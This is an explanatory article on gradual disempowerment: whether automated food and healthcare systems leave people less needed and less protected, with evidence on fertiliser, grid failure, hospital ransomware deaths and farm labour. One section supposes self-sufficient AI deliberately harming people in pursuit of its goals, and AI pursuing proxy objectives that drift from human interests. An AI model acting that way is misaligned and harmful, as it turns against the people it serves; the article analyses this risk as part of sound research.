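# Dependence on automated food production and healthcare, and whether AI systems become more dangerous as people become less necessary

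## What does it mean for a society to need people, and why might losing that need be dangerous?

Most people in industrial countries depend on farms, warehouses, hospitals and drug factories for food and for treatment of serious illness. These increasingly run on automated infrastructure, which consists of machines, software, power and communications that produce and deliver what people need with little human action at each step. So far, such systems have needed people to run them. Some writers on artificial intelligence think this need for workers has also protected the people the systems serve, and that AI able to do the work would remove that protection.

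*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas et al., 2025) argues that economies, states and cultures have served people fairly well because they could not thrive without human participation. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs the AI company Anthropic, writes that democracy ultimately rests on the economy's need for the population as a whole, and that the social contract may stop working if that need goes away.

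Both describe a loss of human necessity, meaning how much an economy, state or machine system needs people's work, taxes, military service or cooperation to keep going. A society may need some of its members far more than others.

### Who depends on whom

The word "dependence" covers three relations here, and they can move in opposite directions.

People depend on food and healthcare systems no matter how many workers those systems employ. Someone in a tenth-floor flat needs the supermarket to have bread even if the bakery employs no one.

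Food and healthcare systems depend on workers. When a warehouse replaces its pickers with robots, it needs fewer workers, so fewer people can stop the food supply by staying home. The town still relies on the warehouse, and just as many people would go hungry if the supply stopped.

Institutions, meaning governments, firms and other lasting organisations, depend on people in several ways. Kulveit and colleagues list labour to run the economy and the administration, taxes to pay for the state, and military service to defend it. Even a dictatorship needs people to staff its security forces. Firms also need customers, and consumer spending makes up around 70% of US GDP. A country could therefore run its farms with hardly anyone and still depend heavily on its population for everything else. But customers mostly spend what they earn as workers, and much tax comes out of wages, so if a society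 stopped needing people's work, they would soon become less useful as customers and taxpayers too, unless it gave them another source of income.

### Tasks, jobs and some terms

A calculator takes over the arithmetic in a bookkeeper's job, but the bookkeeper still decides what to add up. Kulveit and colleagues use the calculator to show what they think is new about AI, which can increasingly do both the arithmetic and the reasoning about when it is worth doing.

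Automating a task often makes the worker more valuable. The online essay *The benevolence of the butcher* treats capital as a multiplier that can make one person's labour worth a thousand times what it was before industry. In this model, output is m × L, where L is the hours people work and m is the boost that machines give to each hour. However large m grows, production stops when L reaches zero. But if machines take over every job in the chain, including repairing the machines, output becomes m × L + A, where A is what machines produce with nobody working. If A is large enough, the goods still arrive when L falls to zero.

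Wages may not fall steadily as people become less necessary. Kulveit and colleagues describe a simple model in which the share of tasks left to people falls to zero over a fixed period. Wages rise at first, then collapse before automation is complete. The model assumes full automation, so it isn't a forecast, but it gives a reason not to treat rising wages as proof that people will stay necessary.

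Four terms recur in the debate.

**Labour requirement** is the hours of human work needed to produce one unit of output, including work done elsewhere in the supply chain. A café that starts buying ready-peeled potatoes saves hours in its own kitchen, but people still have to run the supplier's peeling machine and deliver the potatoes. The labour requirement of a plate of chips therefore falls only by the hours saved in the kitchen minus the hours added elsewhere.

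**Labour share** is the part of national income paid to people for their work. Nearly everything a window cleaner with a bucket and ladder takes in is payment for work, while much of the money from an automatic car wash goes to the machine's owner. If a whole economy shifted from the first kind of business to the second, its labour share would fall. Kulveit and colleagues put the US figure at around 60% and describe it as remarkably stable for over a century, a period that included the arrival of the tractor and the computer. Machines can evidently reduce the labour needed for one product after another without making the economy as a whole need people less, as long as people find other paid work.

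A **proxy objective** is a measurable target that a system pursues in place of what its designers want. If a call centre's managers want satisfied callers but rate staff on how short their calls are, staff will keep their calls short.

**Implicit alignment** is the tendency of institutions to serve people because the institutions depend on their participation, even without votes or laws that require it. "Alignment" here means how far a system gives people what they want. For example, a factory owner might pay to clear snow from a village road so that workers can get to the morning shift. The villagers never voted for this, and those who don't work at the factory also get a clear road. If robots take over the shift, the owner loses that reason to pay for the plough.

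### The argument in five steps

With these terms the argument can be set out as follows.

1. People cannot replace food and healthcare systems themselves. If the shops and hospitals closed, most households could not grow enough to eat, let alone make insulin.
2. Automation lowers the labour requirement of what these systems provide.
3. Machines become able to sustain production alone, including their own repair and power supply.
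4. Institutions provided for people partly because they needed them.
5. Provision therefore weakens.

Researchers can already measure household self-reliance and labour requirements. For example, they can count how many days of food a city holds, how long a hospital can run on paper records, or how many hours of work go into a tonne of wheat. The claims that machines will sustain production alone, and that provision for people will then weaken, are predictions.

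The claim about why institutions provided for people is different in kind because it concerns the past and people's motives. David Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto and a co-author of *Gradual Disempowerment*, defends a strong form of it in an interview with Robert Wiblin. He argues that democracy spread more through competition than through moral progress, because nations that educated their citizens and gave them power built better armies and richer economies. "Life can only get so bad when you're needed," he says. Historians can test parts of this by comparing states that needed their people more with states that needed them less. But they cannot observe a society that did not need people at all, and *Gradual Disempowerment* concedes that implicit alignment is hard to recognise because nobody has seen its absence.

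Evidence for one step of an argument does not establish the others. Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) insist on this for catastrophe arguments in general in *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, and it applies here too. A nearly unstaffed dairy is good evidence that automation lowers labour requirements. It is weak evidence that machines could run the dairy, the grid and the chip factory together without human help, and no evidence about what a government would do next.

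In *Maybe job displacement is an extreme risk*, Jess Whittlestone accepts most of the argument. She says it assumes that AI will do most cognitive tasks better than people, that firms will automate a large majority of valuable work, and that people will not keep high-level control over the AI systems in the economy. She finds these assumptions debatable but reasonable. A reader replied that the list of human cognitive tasks has no fixed end. Nobody programmed computers five hundred years ago, and people using AI may do work that nobody can imagine yet. This is a fair objection to any claim that work must run out, but a weaker one to the possibility that AI learns the new tasks as fast as people do.

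The third step also assumes more than is necessary for some of the harm to occur. Suppose an economy still needed one adult in twenty. There would be every reason to look after that one, but the other nineteen would already be in the position the argument describes. For most people, what matters is the share of people who are still needed, which could shrink long before machines can manage by themselves. A total loss of human influence would require more. Bales concludes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that the most radical forms of disempowerment require extremely strong forms of AI empowerment, and that the case for expecting such empowerment remains speculative.

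### Breakdown, neglect and deliberate harm

Discussions of this subject tend to run together three dangers that have different causes.

A **breakdown** happens when a system that people rely on stops working, for example because of a software fault or a long power cut. It can happen even in a society that needs and values everyone in it. How bad it gets depends on whether people can still do the work by other means. In CBS News' *The AI doom scenario you've never heard of may be the hardest to stop* (2026), the AI researcher Margaret Mitchell warns that people lose skills they stop practising, so there may be no human who can fix an automated system when it fails.

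Under **gradual neglect**, the machines keep running, but less and less of what they make reaches the people who depend on it. CBS News illustrates how this could begin with a hammer manufacturer whose owner has known the workers' families for years and does not want to dismiss them. A competitor installs robots that work all night and cost less than workers. Customers buy the cheapest hammer, so the owner must copy the competitor or close. If every firm faced the same choice, most people could lose their wages, leaving businesses with much less reason to supply them. This could happen without anyone wishing them ill or any machine disobeying an instruction.

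Proxy objectives can have the same effect. A delivery system instructed to minimise cost will drop an unprofitable rural route without needing any attitude towards the people who live there. *Gradual disempowerment*, a profile by the careers advice organisation 80,000 Hours, describes AI systems that follow human directions but still drift from human interests, because the measures of success they advance do not quite match what is good for people. In the worst case that Kulveit and colleagues consider, this drift ends with markets no longer maintaining the supply chains that keep people alive. They state explicitly that it requires no scheme or power grab by AI.

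AI systems can have faults without being hostile, however. In *Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a critique of the paper, Tom Davidson argues that the most convincing versions of the paper's argument depend either on AI systems that fail to pursue what their users want or on a few people gathering power at everyone else's expense. He grants that market competition could concentrate power this way without anyone setting out to seize it.

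**Deliberate harm** would occur if an AI system acted against people because doing so served its goals. As long as the system needs people to run power stations and make chips, destroying humanity would also end its own operation. What the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra calls self-sufficient AI would lack this restraint, because it could maintain and copy itself indefinitely if every human died. Losing the restraint would not in itself give an AI system a reason to harm people, and whether AI systems would have one is a separate dispute. Amodei, who discusses this danger apart from the economic risks, rejects the view that such a conflict is inevitable, or even probable from first principles, but treats it as a real risk.

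The precautions therefore differ. Spare generators and trained staff help a hospital through a breakdown, but they don't make a government keep paying for the hospital.

### From unnecessary to neglected

Small children, and many people who are old or too ill to work, are fed and cared for even though no employer needs them. Ghilarducci's *Making Old People Work* describes welfare states as, at heart, the institutions that determine who can claim an income without working for pay. Being unnecessary therefore does not by itself mean being neglected.

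Pensioners are an imperfect counterexample. *Conflict, Crisis and the Future of Old Age Security* examines the view that pensions come from an implicit contract between generations, in which each supports the one before it and expects the same from the next. On that view, retired people draw on work they have already done. A population that had never worked, and that no later generation of workers would replace, could not appeal to such a contract. Children are loved, but they are also future workers. Existing welfare states show that a society can support some people while it doesn't need their work, but not whether it would continue to do so if it needed hardly anyone.

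Davidson gives more direct reasons to doubt the inference. People without wages may still own capital, which AI systems could invest for them. If AI systems earned their own income, governments could tax it at more than half and give the money to people. Those who hold formal power over the state would still hold it. He expects a severe concentration of wealth and power among humans, and guesses that outcomes in which all humans lose power despite well-aligned AI are about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration or a catastrophe caused by misaligned AI. This counts against the claim that everyone would lose out, but it is much less reassuring for someone who owns nothing, since by his account only a small fraction of people would hold the capital.

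In *Why do we need social singularity?*, Jedlička (2026) complains that gradual scenarios show a society sliding towards catastrophe without people noticing, organising and putting up meaningful opposition. The history of technology supports his objection. But some of the usual forms of resistance work only because somebody needs the people who use them. A strike hurts an employer who cannot replace the strikers, and Kulveit and colleagues expect unions to lose that leverage once AI can do the work. Votes and property do not depend on need as directly, so much of the disagreement is about how well they would hold up if people were no longer needed.

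Davidson asks for the missing examples of activities that would harm people and that someone would have strong incentives to carry out, such as stopping food production, and for some analysis of how strong those incentives would be.

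## How far do food and healthcare depend on automated infrastructure?

The argument begins with the claim that people could not feed or treat themselves if the systems they rely on stopped. The harm would depend on what stopped and for how long. A shop whose card reader fails for an afternoon loses some sales, while a farming region that runs out of diesel at harvest could lose the crop.

### A loaf of bread

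Wheat needs nitrogen to grow. Factories make nitrogen fertiliser by combining nitrogen from the air with hydrogen at high temperature and pressure. The hydrogen usually comes from natural gas. If the gas or electricity supply fails, production stops, although a farmer with a shed full of fertiliser won't be affected until the next season.

Estimates of how many people this fertiliser feeds usually fall between two-fifths and half of humanity, or roughly three to four billion people. Some of them could still be fed if the factories closed, because farmers could grow more beans and clover, which take nitrogen from the air, and people could eat grain that now goes to animals. But these changes to farming would take several seasons, and people would still need food during that time.

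The farmer also needs diesel to plough, sow and harvest, because the tractor can't run without it. Many newer tractors steer themselves by satellite, but the farmer depends less on this. If the signal fails, a driver can usually take the wheel, though some rows will be crooked.

Crops in dry regions also depend on pumps. *The Fragile State of Industrial Agriculture* (Moersdorf, Rivers and colleagues, 2023) reports that irrigated land makes up about 20% of all cultivated land and produces 40% of the world's food. Electric or diesel pumps deliver much of the irrigation water. Crops can survive a day without irrigation, but probably not a month in a dry summer.

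The mills and bakeries that turn harvested grain into bread stop almost at once without electricity. Bread keeps at room temperature, but milk and meat need cold stores and refrigerated lorries all the way to the shop.

The loaves then go to a warehouse, where software keeps track of which shop ordered what and which lorry should carry it. If that software fails, it can delay the bread even when every machine works and the driver is waiting, because nobody has the list of orders. At the shop, a till that cannot reach the bank can take only cash.

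Something like this happened in June 2025 to United Natural Foods (UNFI), one of North America's largest grocery wholesalers and the main supplier of Whole Foods supermarkets. After finding intruders in its network, the company shut down systems that it used to take and fill orders. Some shops had bare shelves, and UNFI needed about three weeks to restore its main systems. It estimated that it lost $350 million to $400 million in sales. There was no general shortage of food, because farms and factories were still producing and most customers could shop elsewhere.

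A long power cut would be harder to work around because it would hit several stages at once. *A Review of Cybersecurity Incidents in the Food and Agriculture Sector* (2024) notes that the US government counts food and agriculture as one of 16 critical infrastructure sectors, and that losing a lifeline service immediately affects the other sectors. A shop could not order more bread from a bakery that had also lost power, and the phones might be down.

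### If industry stopped everywhere

Moersdorf and colleagues estimated what would happen to harvests if electricity grids failed around the world. They considered four possible causes: nuclear explosions high in the atmosphere, which would damage electronics far below; a severe solar storm; coordinated cyberattacks; and a pandemic much deadlier than COVID-19. In the pandemic case, the equipment would be undamaged, but the grid would fail because workers were too frightened to come in and maintain it. After nuclear explosions or a solar storm, repairs could be slow because large transformers are often custom-built and take 12 to 24 months to make even when factories are working.

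Nobody can test this by experiment, so the researchers compared places that farm with different amounts of these inputs. They used maps of wheat, corn, rice and soybean, which together supply 57% of the calories and 61% of the protein in the human diet. For each crop, they fitted a statistical model linking yields around 2010 to nitrogen, pesticides, irrigation, machinery, climate and soil. They then reduced the inputs to what would be left after the disaster and calculated the new yield. The prediction for a highly industrial wheat field that loses its inputs is therefore based on fields that already use fewer inputs, allowing for differences in climate and soil.

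The model treats each input as changing yield by a percentage. In its simplest form:

ln(expected yield) = β₀ + β₁x₁ + β₂x₂ + …

Each x is an input or a local condition, and each β measures how strongly it affects yield. Because the effects add up on a logarithmic scale, losing irrigation reduces a field's yield by the same percentage whether or not the field still has fertiliser. The researchers compared the highest and lowest levels of each input and found that nitrogen made the largest difference for wheat (45%), irrigation for corn (40%) and machinery for soybean (36%).

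The researchers assume that in the first year electric irrigation pumps stop but tractors keep running, because stored diesel would last farms about a year. Fertiliser factories close, leaving stocks equal to about 12% of a normal year's use, and the researchers assume a similar share for pesticides. People slaughter most livestock for food, so there is less manure. From the second year there is no fuel, synthetic fertiliser or pesticide, and farmers work with hand tools and draft cattle.

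| Crop | Yield loss in the first year | Yield loss after stocks run out |
|---|---|---|
| Wheat | 37% | 48% |
| Corn | 30% | 48% |
| Rice | 32% | 35% |
| Soybean | 15% | 42% |

Yields fall most in the most industrial farming regions. Average losses in North America rise from about 30% to almost 48%, and parts of Central Europe lose up to 75%. In Africa, where many farmers use little fertiliser or machinery, yields fall by about 26%. But those farms already tend to produce less, so adopting their methods elsewhere would protect against a rare disaster but reduce food production every year.

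Losses would probably be larger than Moersdorf and colleagues estimate. They had no suitable data on seeds, for example, and most corn grows from hybrid seed that companies breed for well-fertilised fields. Few farmers in industrial countries know how to work a large farm with cattle. They also assume that enough transport survives to bring supplies to farms and carry food away. An earlier estimate, based on yields before industrial farming, was a 60% loss.

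The model's overall pattern is more believable than any single percentage. It predicts that rice yields would rise by more than 10% without pesticides, a result the researchers suspect comes from poor data. It also overestimates yields where they are already very low, so it may understate the harm to poor farmers.

If the wheat harvest fell by 48%, fewer than 48% of people would go without food, because people could eat the corn and soybean that now feed large numbers of animals. The world's food reserves typically last four to seven months, which would help people through a bad season but not through several years without industry. Feeding a city also requires somebody to store, mill and deliver the harvest. In the scenario, the countryside would still grow a good deal of food, but people in city tower blocks depend on lorries, lifts and water pumps, which would have no power.

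### A hospital patient

Suppose a man arrives at hospital with pneumonia. A doctor opens his electronic record and sees that he is allergic to penicillin. The laboratory analyses his blood and sends the result to a screen on the ward. Pharmacy software checks the prescribed antibiotic against the drugs he already takes, and an electric pump delivers it into his vein at a set rate. When he goes home, the hospital sends a claim to his insurer.

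If the record system fails, the doctor can ask the patient about allergies, provided he is awake and remembers them. If the laboratory's network fails, the analyser may still work, but somebody has to carry the result to the ward. A fault in the pharmacy software removes an automatic check and may stop the pharmacist from seeing the prescription. The drip pump and any ventilator need electricity, so hospitals keep batteries and generators. A failure in the claims system wouldn't affect the patient's treatment that day, but after a few weeks the hospital might struggle to pay its suppliers and staff.

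A cyberattack on Brockton Hospital in Massachusetts in April 2026 shows how unevenly these parts can fail. Hughes reports in *Cyberattack continues to disrupt operations at Signature Healthcare* that four days after the hospital's owner discovered the attack, staff were working on paper and ambulances were going elsewhere. Laboratory work continued with delays. Chemotherapy had resumed and surgery was going ahead as scheduled, but the pharmacies could not fill prescriptions. The hospital expected to continue like this for another two weeks.

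The claims system failed nationwide in February 2024, when a ransomware attack disabled Change Healthcare, a company that passes claims and payments between insurers and much of American medicine. Ransomware is malicious software that locks an organisation out of its systems until it pays. Pharmacies could not check what a patient's insurance would cover, and some patients had to pay the full price or wait. Many hospitals and doctors went unpaid for weeks even though their own computers worked. Neprash, Dameff and Tully (2024) warn that patient care may depend on outside organisations in this way, and suggest that clinicians work closely with information security staff.

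### Other hospital outages

Some of the largest outages were not caused by attacks. On July 19, 2024, the security company CrowdStrike sent a faulty update to computers running Microsoft software, and many of them crashed. The American Hospital Association's *CrowdStrike Technology Outage Causing Global Disruption, Including Impacts on Hospitals* (2024) told members that day that the effects varied by hospital. A later study in JAMA Network Open, covered in Fierce Healthcare's *CrowdStrike IT outage disrupted digital services at hundreds of hospitals, study estimates*, found that at least 759 US hospitals had disruptions. It identified 1,098 disrupted digital services, including 239 that directly served patients, 169 that supported hospital operations and 58 that supported research. Many came back within hours, so the count does not mean that 759 hospitals stopped treating people.

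A ransomware attack on the University of Mississippi Medical Center in February 2026 caused one of the largest hospital outages of the year. *Major cyberattack forces closure of clinics across Mississippi* (Lyngaas, 2026) reports that the centre shut down all its computer systems as a precaution, cancelled elective procedures and closed all 35 of its clinics, which treated conditions from cancer to chronic pain. Infosecurity Magazine's *University of Mississippi Medical Center Still Offline After Ransomware Attack* says the centre runs seven hospitals with more than 10,000 staff and planned to keep the clinics closed until at least February 25. Emergency rooms stayed open, with doctors using pen and paper.

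Smaller hospitals have since had similar trouble. In October 2026, DysruptionHub's *Cyberattack diverts critical patients from Community Medical Center in Nebraska* (2026) described a hospital in Falls City that sent critical patients elsewhere while it replaced its computers and network. In November, Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California took systems offline and its pharmacy warned of delayed prescriptions, according to Topping's *Ridgecrest Regional Hospital in California takes systems offline after cyber incident* (2026).

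The research firm Comparitech counted 134 confirmed ransomware attacks on US healthcare providers in 2025, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Cookeville Medical Center Notifies Patients After July 2025 Ransomware Attack* (2026). Not all of these attacks interrupted care. Some attackers mainly steal data, which can harm patients without delaying treatment.

### Do patients die?

News reports of cancelled hospital appointments can't show how many patients would have survived if the computers had worked. McGlave, Neprash and Nikpay tried to find out in *Hacked to Pieces?*, using claims from Medicare, the US public insurance programme mainly for people aged 65 and over. They identified 74 ransomware attacks that affected 163 hospitals between 2016 and 2021.

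Attackers tended to hit larger hospitals, so comparing attacked hospitals with all others could mislead. The researchers instead followed each attacked hospital from five weeks before the attack to several weeks after it, and compared the changes with those at hospitals in the same state but outside its local area. Nothing they measured consistently predicted when an attack would come, which makes it more plausible that the attack caused the changes.

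During the first week, hospitals treated 17% to 25% fewer Medicare patients, depending on the department. Income from outpatient imaging, such as X-rays and CT scans, fell by 44%, and 26% fewer emergency patients arrived by ambulance. The number of clinicians treating patients stayed about the same, so a staff shortage doesn't explain the fall. Patient numbers recovered within two to three weeks.

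The effect on deaths was harder to measure because people still in hospital on a given day tend to be sicker than those who have already gone home. A before-and-after comparison would therefore include deaths that would have happened without the attack. To estimate the attack's effect on patients who were already in hospital when it began, McGlave and colleagues measured the difference in deaths at the attacked hospitals and subtracted the equivalent difference at hospitals that were working normally.

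In their working paper, this effect was a rise of 0.77 percentage points in the in-hospital death rate, a relative increase of about 21%. The evidence was fairly weak, because chance alone would produce a difference this large about seven times in a hundred if attacks had no effect. When they used hospitals that were attacked later as the comparison group, the increase was 1.2 percentage points.

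In the published version, Neprash, McGlave and Nikpay (2026) found stronger evidence after comparing attacked hospitals with a more closely matched group. The appendix reports that the in-hospital death rate, normally about 3.7%, rose by 1.27 or 1.40 percentage points, depending on the comparison group. Out of 1,000 such patients, about 37 would ordinarily die in hospital, and an attack would add 13 or 14 deaths. Leaving out the two largest attacks lowered the estimates only slightly but made them less certain.

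The working paper also found bigger increases, of 36% to 55%, in the 31 attacks where news reports mentioned diverted ambulances or delayed care. For Black patients the increase was 62% to 73%. But it found no matching rise in deaths within 30 days of discharge. Some patients may have died in hospital who would otherwise have died soon after going home, or the study may have been too small to detect the difference, so we can't assume that the rise in hospital deaths equals the number of people who lost years of life.

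*Ransomware increases hospital deaths significantly*, from the security company ThreatDown, quotes researchers' estimate that attacks killed 42 to 67 Medicare patients between 2016 and 2021. The estimate predates the larger ones in the researchers' published paper, and it excludes younger patients and people with other insurance. It is still small for six years of attacks across the United States. Hospitals depend on their software enough that suddenly losing it kills some patients, but most patients in hospital during an attack survive.

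### Why a few suppliers matter

The toll stayed low partly because other hospitals were open. McGlave and colleagues found that hospitals near an attacked one took in nearly all the emergency patients it lost, and that deaths among their own patients did not rise. Only about 4% of US hospitals were attacked during the study, but one in four local hospital markets had to absorb patients from an attacked hospital. Sending patients elsewhere works less well in rural areas, where the next hospital may be more than 100 miles away.

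Sending patients to neighbouring hospitals also fails if those hospitals depend on the same supplier. Suppose ten hospitals in a city each use a different software company, and each company has a 1% chance of failing in any week. Over 1,000 weeks, the city should expect about 100 hospital failures, nearly always one at a time, leaving nine hospitals to take the patients. If all ten use the same company, the city should expect about ten failures, each affecting every hospital at once. The average hospital spends the same amount of time without its software in both cases, but when the hospitals share a supplier, each failure leaves patients with nowhere else to go.

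It can be sensible for hospitals to choose the same company, because a large supplier can afford better engineers and so may fail less often than a small one. If its chance of failure were 0.2% a week instead of 1%, each hospital would lose far less time. But all ten hospitals would still fail together in about two weeks out of every 1,000, and the city's emergency plans would need to cover those weeks.

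The food trade has a similar weakness. Moersdorf and colleagues describe a food system that researchers call "robust, yet fragile". Trade lets a country with a poor harvest buy from abroad, but many countries buy from the same few exporters, such as the United States. If a major exporter stopped selling, others might ban exports to protect their own supplies. Countries that rely on imports could then run short even while the world had enough food.

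### What automation prevents

Counting only these failures makes automation look more dangerous than it is, because automation also prevents shortages and mistakes. Refrigeration keeps food from spoiling, stock software can order more flour before a bakery runs out, and prescribing software can warn a tired doctor about a patient's allergy. Newspapers rarely report such cases because nothing went wrong.

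The ransomware study indirectly supports this reply. If more patients die when electronic systems stop working, those systems were probably helping to keep patients alive. But the increase in deaths measures the harm of losing the systems without warning, which could be larger than the benefit of having them. A hospital that had always used paper would have filing clerks, printed forms and staff who knew the routine, whereas a hospital under attack has to improvise.

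The benefits are clearer for food. The yield model that predicts such heavy losses without fertiliser, pumps and machinery also estimates how much they add to every normal harvest. Giving them up to avoid dependence would cause much of the same loss. A more attractive precaution is to keep the machines and prepare for their failure, for instance by protecting the electricity grid. Moersdorf and colleagues recommend this. They also discuss larger food stores, but warn that building these up could raise food prices and worsen hunger in the meantime.

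### How much of this is AI?

Very little of today's dependence is on AI. The inputs in the crop model are fertiliser, pesticides, pumps and farm machinery, all of which farmers used before personal computers existed. The outages above affected ordinary software for patient records, orders, payments and security. Some of these products may contain AI, but the failure of an AI model does not appear to have caused any of the outages.

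A precise percentage would be hard to give because the same product often combines machinery, ordinary software and AI. One way to tell them apart is to ask what staff would do if one of them disappeared. If a hospital loses its scanner, it can't produce an image. If it loses the ordinary software that stores and sends images, the scan may exist, but the doctor on the ward can't see it. If it loses an AI program that marks suspicious areas, a radiologist can still read the scan, perhaps more slowly and with a greater chance of missing something.

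Similarly, a supermarket that loses its AI sales forecast can order roughly what sold last week and accept some waste. If it loses the ordering system itself, the manager may know exactly what to buy but have no way to order it.

This could change without AI becoming any more capable. Suppose the hospital stops replacing radiologists who retire, because the AI reads most scans well enough. Each year, losing the AI would leave more scans that nobody has time to read, until the hospital needed the AI as much as it needs the scanner. It would still need the scanner, the network and electricity, because the AI depends on them.

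## Has automation reduced the number of people needed to produce food?

Machines have been taking over farm work for well over a century, so farming provides the longest record for checking whether automation reduces the need for labour. In 1900, roughly two in five American workers farmed. In 2022, farms provided about 2.6 million jobs, or 1.2% of all US jobs (Kassel, 2023, *Agriculture and its related industries provide 10.4 percent of U.S. employment*).

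Most other countries have moved the same way, though often later and less far. Agriculture employed about 44% of the world's workers in 1991 and 40% in 2000, according to IndexMundi's *World*, which reproduces estimates by the International Labour Organization. The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Employment indicators 2000–2023 (July 2025 update)* (2025) puts the share in 2023 at 26.1%, or 916 million people, including those in forestry and fishing. The share was 46% in Africa and 5% in Europe.

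These shares are only a rough guide to how many workers food production needs. Where other jobs are scarce, six family members may work a plot that two could farm. If four of them take jobs at a new clothing factory, agriculture's share of employment falls even though nobody has bought a machine. A country can also reduce its farm workforce by importing food. As Our World in Data explains, statisticians have to estimate the figures for countries without good surveys, so the worldwide trend is more reliable than a comparison between two poor countries.

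### Output and labour on American farms

The United States has better records. USDA Economic Research Service's *Agricultural Productivity in the United States*, updated in June 2026 by the research arm of the US Department of Agriculture, compares what farms produced with what they used from 1948 to 2023. Output rose by 210%, to 3.1 times its 1948 level, while labour fell by 76%, to 0.24 times its 1948 level. Dividing one by the other gives the change in farm labour per unit of output:

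0.24 ÷ 3.1 ≈ 0.08

By this measure, an amount of food that took 100 hours of farm work in 1948 took about eight in 2023.

The true fall in hours was probably somewhat different, because the government's economists adjust the labour figure for changes in the make-up of the workforce. They also count workers supplied by contractors as a purchased service rather than as labour. If a grower replaces ten pickers with ten hired through a contractor, the farm's recorded labour falls even though just as many people pick the fruit.

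The number of farm workers also fell sharply. According to USDA Economic Research Service's *Farm Labor*, the number of farmers and family members working on US farms fell from 7.60 million in 1950 to 2.06 million in 2000. The number of hired workers, which here includes those who worked for contractors, fell from 2.33 million to 1.13 million.

Machines account for only part of the reduction in farm labour. If better seed doubles the wheat in a field, the driver still crosses the field about as many times, so the labour per tonne falls by nearly half without any new machinery. Farmers' use of fertiliser, energy, feed, purchased services and other materials rose by 109% over the same 75 years, while their use of land fell by 28%. Breeders also improved crops and animals. The national figures don't separate the hours saved by tractors from those saved by higher yields.

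The decline has also been uneven. Farm labour fell by more than 4% a year in the mid-1950s. It rose by about 1.5% a year between 2007 and 2019, then fell by about 2% a year until 2023. Kassel (2014), in *Agriculture and its related industries provide 9.2 percent of U.S. employment*, found slightly more than 2.6 million farm jobs in 2012, almost exactly the same number as in 2022. Farmers had already mechanised most of the work that machines did well, and much of the remaining work was harder to mechanise.

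### Why wheat is easier to harvest than strawberries

A wheat field ripens almost all at once. The grain is hard and dry, and the farmer has no further use for the plant. A combine harvester can therefore cut down the whole crop, beat the grain loose and blow away the chaff.

Strawberries ripen over several weeks, so a picker has to return to the same plant every few days, find the red berries under the leaves, leave the green ones and avoid bruising anything. Engineers can build a machine that picks a strawberry, but a grower will buy it only if it picks good strawberries fast enough to be cheaper than a person. Labour therefore remains a large part of the cost of growing fruit. In 2022, wages and contract labour made up 40% of production expenses on American fruit and nut farms, compared with 12% on all farms, according to the USDA Economic Research Service.

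Sometimes people make a task easier to automate by changing the crop. In the 1960s, California's growers of canning tomatoes switched to mechanical harvesters after breeders produced a firmer tomato that ripened all at once. Dents hardly matter in tomatoes that will be made into ketchup, but strawberries for the fresh market are harder to harvest by machine because shoppers can see the damage.

Milking and meat cutting differ in a similar way. A cow's four teats are in roughly the same place every day, and she'll often walk to the milking stall herself if there is feed in it. The milk leaves through a pipe. Machines have drawn the milk for about a century, and robots can now also find the teats and attach the cups.

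American meat and poultry plants still employed more than half a million people in 2021, about a third of the 1.7 million workers in food and drink manufacturing, according to the USDA Economic Research Service's *Ag and Food Sectors and the Economy*. Boning a shoulder of pork is hard to automate because the knife has to follow the bone through soft meat that moves, each carcass is a slightly different size, and a cut in the wrong place wastes expensive meat. Machines are better at simpler cuts, such as splitting a carcass, and at handling chickens, which farmers breed to be much the same size.

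Some machines make a job easier without removing it. In orchards, hydraulic platforms lift pickers to the fruit so that they don't have to climb ladders, and conveyor belts save them from carrying heavy loads. These aids let more people do the work, and the USDA Economic Research Service thinks they may be one reason women's share of farm labouring jobs rose from 18.6% in 2009 to 26.4% in 2022.

### How much labour do farm robots save?

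A milking robot frees the farmer from attaching cups every morning and evening. The farmer still has to fetch cows that won't come in, clean the equipment and sometimes get up when an alarm goes off at night. Estimates of the labour saved range from almost nothing to a third or more, partly because some cover only milking while others cover all farm work.

A machine can cut the labour for one task by a much larger percentage than it cuts a farm's total labour. Suppose a dairy uses 100 hours of labour a week, half of it for milking, and a robot removes 60% of the milking hours. The robot's maker could truthfully advertise a 60% saving in milking labour, but the dairy's total labour has fallen by 30 hours, or 30%.

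Robotic weeders use cameras to tell a lettuce from a weed, then kill the weed with a blade, a spray or a laser. In field trials with lettuce and broccoli, camera-guided blades have reduced hand-weeding time by roughly a fifth to a half compared with an ordinary mechanical weeder. A crew still has to remove the weeds the machine misses, especially those close to the crop's stem, where a small error would kill the plant.

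Independent measurements of driverless tractors are scarcer. Satellite steering saves little labour if the driver still sits in the cab. If one person can supervise four tractors, the hours spent driving fall by 75%, but somebody still has to attach the equipment, refill the seed and clear blockages. How much a farm saves depends on how often these jobs come up and what the former drivers do with their time.

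National figures don't yet show robots shrinking the farm workforce. The USDA Economic Research Service found that paid jobs in the livestock sector rose by 19%, or about 42,000, between 2010 and 2024. This is evidence against the idea that robots have already replaced most livestock workers, though individual farms may have saved a good deal of labour while others expanded. Labour costs in dairy farming stayed at about the same share of income for two decades, but this could hide some savings, because a farm that uses fewer hours at higher wages may spend the same amount.

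### Seasonal workers

Demand for seasonal workers gives a better idea of what farmers still can't automate cheaply. The H-2A visa programme lets American farmers hire foreign workers for seasonal jobs, usually for up to ten months, after trying to recruit in the United States. The government approved just over 48,000 of these positions in the 2005 fiscal year and around 385,000 in 2024.

The number of US farm jobs approved for temporary foreign workers has kept rising. The U.S. Department of Labor's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2025) lists 398,258 approved positions in the 2025 fiscal year. The department's *H-2A Temporary Agricultural Program* (2026) lists 349,867 between October 2025 and June 2026, about 10% more than in the same nine months a year earlier. About 81% of these were for labourers in fields, nurseries and greenhouses. Another 36,786 were for farm equipment operators,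 so farmers were recruiting abroad even for jobs that already used machines.

The average position in 2024 lasted less than six months, so 385,000 positions amounted to about 184,000 full-year jobs. Only about 80% of approved positions have led to a visa in recent years, partly because some employers don't follow through and some workers fill more than one position.

The sevenfold rise also overstates the growth in farmers' need for labour, because fewer young immigrants now enter farm work by other routes. In 1998–2000, as many as 22% of hired crop workers were new to farming, but that share has since fallen to below 4%. Some H-2A workers are therefore doing jobs that other migrants used to do. The rise is still good evidence that farmers have trouble finding workers.

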